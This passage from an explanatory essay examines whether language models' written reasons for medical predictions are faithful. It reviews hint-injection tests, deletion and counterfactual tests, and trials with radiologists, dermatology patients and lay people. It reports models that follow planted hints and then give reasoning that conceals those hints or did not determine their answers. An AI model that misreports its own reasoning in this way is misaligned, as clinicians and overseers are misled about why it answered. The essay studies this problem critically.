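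Another way is to give the language model the patient's record and the score of 28, and ask it to explain the score. The language model has no access to the readmission model's formula. It would probably mention her high urea because medical texts link urea to failing kidneys, but the readmission model ignores urea. If a software fault had changed the score to 10, the language model could have written an equally fluent paragraph about why she was at low risk.

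A hospital could also do without a separate predictive model and ask the language model for both the prediction and its reasons. This doesn't guarantee that the reasons are faithful. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and calculates each from all the text before it. Reasons written after the prediction therefore can't have influenced it, but reasons written before it, known as a chain of thought, can. Even then, the model also calculates the prediction from the patient's notes, and may reach the same one whatever reasons it has written.

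| What the language model does | What connects the text to the prediction | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Puts calculated importance scores into words | The scores, which anyone can compare with the text | Faulty scores, misreported scores, added claims about causes |
| Gives reasons for another model's prediction | Only the prediction itself | Sensible medical reasons that the other model never used |
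| Gives reasons for its own prediction | The same network writes both, and earlier text can affect later text | Reasons that leave out what determined the answer |

### A language model that only fetches results

The safest design gives the language model the least to invent. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2023) built TalkToModel, a system in which the language model translates a user's question into a command from a fixed list. An ordinary program runs the command on the predictive model and inserts the result into a prepared sentence.

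Suppose the nurse asks whether her patient would still get home visits with normal creatinine. The language model translates this into a command to set creatinine to normal and recalculate the score. The program, not the language model, then calculates the score as 18 and reports that this is below the cut-off of 23.

The language model can still run the wrong calculation. "How important is creatinine?" could mean this patient's Shapley value or the permutation importance over all patients, and either could be calculated correctly. Repeating the interpreted question in the answer would help the nurse notice a misunderstanding. Xuan and colleagues tested a chatbot with another safeguard, which tells users when the explanation on their screen can't answer their question.

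In an evaluation with a disease-prediction model, 73% of health workers agreed that they would use TalkToModel rather than a point-and-click tool. This result measures preference, while the evidence for the design's faithfulness comes from how it works. TalkToModel can report only what someone can calculate from the predictive model, so it can't tell the nurse that the blood sample dates from the night of admission, or why failing kidneys matter.

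### Testing the reasons a model states

When a language model explains its own answer, there is usually no formula to check the explanation against, so researchers change one detail of the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that detail.

Suppose a language model reads a patient's notes and predicts that she will return to hospital. A tester then adds a line in which a ward clerk guesses that she will stay well. If the prediction changes and the model's new reasons discuss only how well she walks, those reasons have left out what changed the prediction. *Position* (2026) describes a version of the test that starts from the model's reasoning. Researchers alter the factors the reasoning presented as decisive and check whether the model then behaves as the reasoning implies.

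In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced a test that adds cues to a model's prompt. They either gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A or added a remark that the user thought a particular answer was right. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the cues and instead gave plausible arguments for the answer the cue favoured.

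Those models had not been trained to reason at length before they answered. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested two models that had this training and reported the results in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers inserted hints into questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. The hint was mentioned in the written reasoning in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

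Hints are artificial, so *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) examined the facts already in a question. A second language model rewrote the question with one fact changed, and a statistical model estimated how much each fact affected the answer. The researchers compared these effects with the facts the explanations cited. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

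### Results on medical questions in 2026

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three leading commercial models from 2025 on 100 questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. In one experiment, they added a hint that a wrong option was correct.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Mentioned the wrong hint |
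|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that it is not very surprising for models trained to follow instructions to accept a direct statement from the user. The explanations' failure to mention that statement matters more. On a ward, a referral letter with a wrong diagnosis could influence the model in a similar way, and a doctor who read only the model's reasons might think the model had reached the same diagnosis independently. The researchers searched the explanations for set phrases, so they may have missed some subtle mentions.

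One bias from 2023 had almost disappeared. When the correct answer to every example question was option B, the three models hardly ever chose B on the test question when it was wrong. So a result for one model and one kind of cue may not hold for other models or cues.

The researchers also deleted the passages that the reasoning cited, one at a time. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, using six models and 150 exam questions. In one question, a newborn girl had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini cited all of these among its reasons. Deleting the heart defect changed its answer, but deleting the facial features or the mother's history did not. Across all models and questions, deleting a cited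 concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

The other three-quarters of the reasons could still be true. Suppose a model predicts readmission if either creatinine or urea is high, and a patient's notes report that both are. Deleting either one leaves the prediction unchanged, although the model uses both. Exam questions often contain several signs of the same disease, which could also explain why deletions changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones, a pattern that Bolla and colleagues attribute to shortcuts.

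Language models can also change their answers when a question is only reworded. Bolla and colleagues had each question reworded with all its medical details kept, and the six models gave a different answer to about 23% of the reworded questions on average. Removing a cited reason therefore changed the answer about as often as rewording the question did. The reasons may have mattered even less than the headline figure suggests, or the test may be too noisy to tell. Repeating each deletion many times, and deleting related facts together, would help show which is true.

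Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, altered details in questions, such as a patient's age or the severity of a disease, and checked whether the reasoning changed as well as the answer. They tested 14 models, most of them small. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", a model still wrote about the acute illness and recommended the same drug. In 72.9% of such edits, the reasoning did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same.

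Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and thought the original answer was still defensible for 98.5% of them, so the models were usually right not to change it. Miller's survey also found that good explanations leave out details that make no difference. For both reasons, the figure probably overstates the problem. Other results from Xu, Gao and colleagues are harder to explain this way. Accuracy stayed about the same when the models had to continue from damaged reasoning, and when they answered without writing any reasoning. The displayed reasoning therefore seems to have been largely unnecessary for answering these exam questions.

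Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such tests. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a paper whose title claims that reasoning "can be faithful without hint verbalization", and another on how the results depend on the program used to detect mentions. Training may make stated reasons more faithful. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a trained model's reasoning first supports the answer "yes", then states that the model is deferring to the user's opinion, and ends with "no". A reader can correctly predict from this that the model would have answered "yes" without the user's opinion.

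### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Experts might still make better decisions with explanations that fail these tests. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each read a short description and at least one scan for 20 patients and typed in a diagnosis for each. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

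Radiologists given the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than radiologists working alone and 7.2 points higher than those given the single diagnosis. The 95% interval for the 7.2-point difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics (p = 0.081).

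Part of the gain may have come from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. That difference alone could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. The benefit remained significant after a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct. But Spitzer and colleagues found no significant effect when they kept only the cases where the diagnoses and explanations were equally correct or incorrect in every format. They point out that this also removed the cases where GPT-4's help made the most difference.

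They think the reasoning helped radiologists judge when GPT-4 was wrong. Radiologists adopted wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, whereas with the list of five diagnoses they adopted a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time, which supports this view. But they did about as well with the single diagnosis, adopting wrong ones 25% to 31% of the time. The reasoning seems mainly to have made them more willing to accept correct diagnoses.

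It is also unclear whether they were checking the reasons. When the diagnosis was right, they accepted it 94% of the time if the step-by-step explanation contained errors and 91% of the time if the explanation was correct. Some may have recognised the disease once they saw its name.

### Lay people and physicians judge skin diseases

In the dermatology trial reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained image models to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. They sent each diagnosis, right or wrong, to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, and asked it only to write reasons supporting the diagnosis. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

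In the first experiment, 623 lay people decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the image model was right about 10 of them. People saw the model's prediction either alone or with a heatmap, similar photographs or the written reasons.

| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the model was right | Change in accuracy when the model was wrong |
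|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With written reasons | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written reasons made people follow the model more often whether it was right or wrong, like the persuasive explanation in the nurses' example. People's overall accuracy rose most with the written reasons, by 7.7 points, because the model was right five times out of six. On these figures, people would be more accurate with written reasons than with the prediction alone if the model was right in more than about 58% of cases, and less accurate if it was right less often.

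In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the disease in each photograph from a much wider range of possibilities. Their accuracy rose by about 26 points with the prediction alone and 18 points with written reasons. The 8-point difference was not statistically significant (the interval ran from 21 points worse to 4 points better with written reasons), so the trial doesn't establish that the reasons made the physicians less accurate.

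Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy. Xu, Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that experience protected the physicians, and the finding that medical students relied on the model more gives some support to this view. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without help, so their accuracy could not fall much. If a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis, her accuracy would not have changed.

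### Why the trials point in different directions

The results for experts may conflict less than they seem to, because a benefit of 1 to 4 points from written reasons would fall within both trials' intervals. However, the tasks are too different to combine the estimates.

| | Radiology | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 101 radiologists, with 13.6 years' medical experience on average | 153 primary care physicians, with 6 years' experience on average |
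| Evidence about each patient | Short description and scans | One photograph |
| Source of the diagnosis | GPT-4, which also wrote the reasons | A separate image model, with reasons from GPT-4V |
| How often the diagnosis was right | 75% for the single diagnosis, 80% with step-by-step reasoning | About 79% |

The radiologists were working in their own specialty, so if the reasoning described a finding on the scan, they could look for it and judge whether it fitted the diagnosis. The primary care physicians had less specialist knowledge and saw the photographs without the patients' histories, so they had less to check the reasoning against. The lay people could see that a mole had an uneven border but could not tell how much that mattered. Orson Xu, the lead author, says in Zewe's article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician compares an explanation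 with a diagnosis she already has in mind, while a lay person may use it to form an initial opinion.

The instructions to the language models also differed. Step-by-step reasoning can change GPT-4's own diagnosis, and may have improved its diagnoses in the radiology trial. GPT-4V could not change the image model's diagnosis, so it had to argue for that diagnosis even when it was wrong.

Expertise doesn't always help people use written reasons well. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 gave its judgment and, in some conditions, written reasons. The reasons did not significantly improve accuracy. They made people more likely to accept GPT-4's wrong judgments, and the tutors' average time per decision rose from about 6 seconds to 10. What counts as good praise is partly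 a matter of opinion, so the tutors had no scan or laboratory result to settle a doubtful claim.

### Reasons that an expert can check

Suppose a language model predicts that a patient will return to hospital and gives a stay in another hospital last month as one of its reasons. A nurse can confirm the stay by telephone and judge whether it matters. The stated reason is useful to her even if the model would have made the same prediction without that fact. Similarly, a reader can check each step of a mathematical proof without knowing how the mathematician thought of the theorem.

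*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model can be complete and correct even though its stated reasoning did not cause its answer. An expert can still use such reasoning to judge whether the answer is right, as long as she treats it as an argument about the patient and not as a description of the model. Faithfulness tests and decision trials can therefore give different results for the same text.

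An argument about a patient is rarely as conclusive as a proof, because true facts can support a wrong diagnosis if the text leaves out other facts. In the dermatology trial, GPT-4V seldom invented signs of disease, but it often cited criteria that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the image model had mistaken a harmless but unusual mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole didn't match the other. An expert therefore also needs to look for evidence against the diagnosis.

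She will find this easier if she has made her own diagnosis first. When physicians in the dermatology trial saw the model's answer before giving their own, more of them were right only in cases where the model was right. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, when the answer came with written reasons. But the order made no significant difference to their final accuracy.

The terms used in an explanation also matter. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 82.7% on diagnostic accuracy when given explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's own, and 79.9% when given only the prediction. A language model did not write these explanations, so the result supports giving experts reasons in their own terms more than any particular way of generating those reasons.

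When the question is about the model, experts need reasons that reflect how it actually produced its output, and reasons they can check against the case are not enough. Checkable reasons would not have exposed the markers in the COVID-19 X-rays, because a language model could have supported those diagnoses by describing cloudy lungs. They would also not be enough for a refused customer with a right to know which procedure the company actually applied to her data. A hospital could make the difference clear by labelling such text "points to check in this patient's record" instead of "why the model gave this score".
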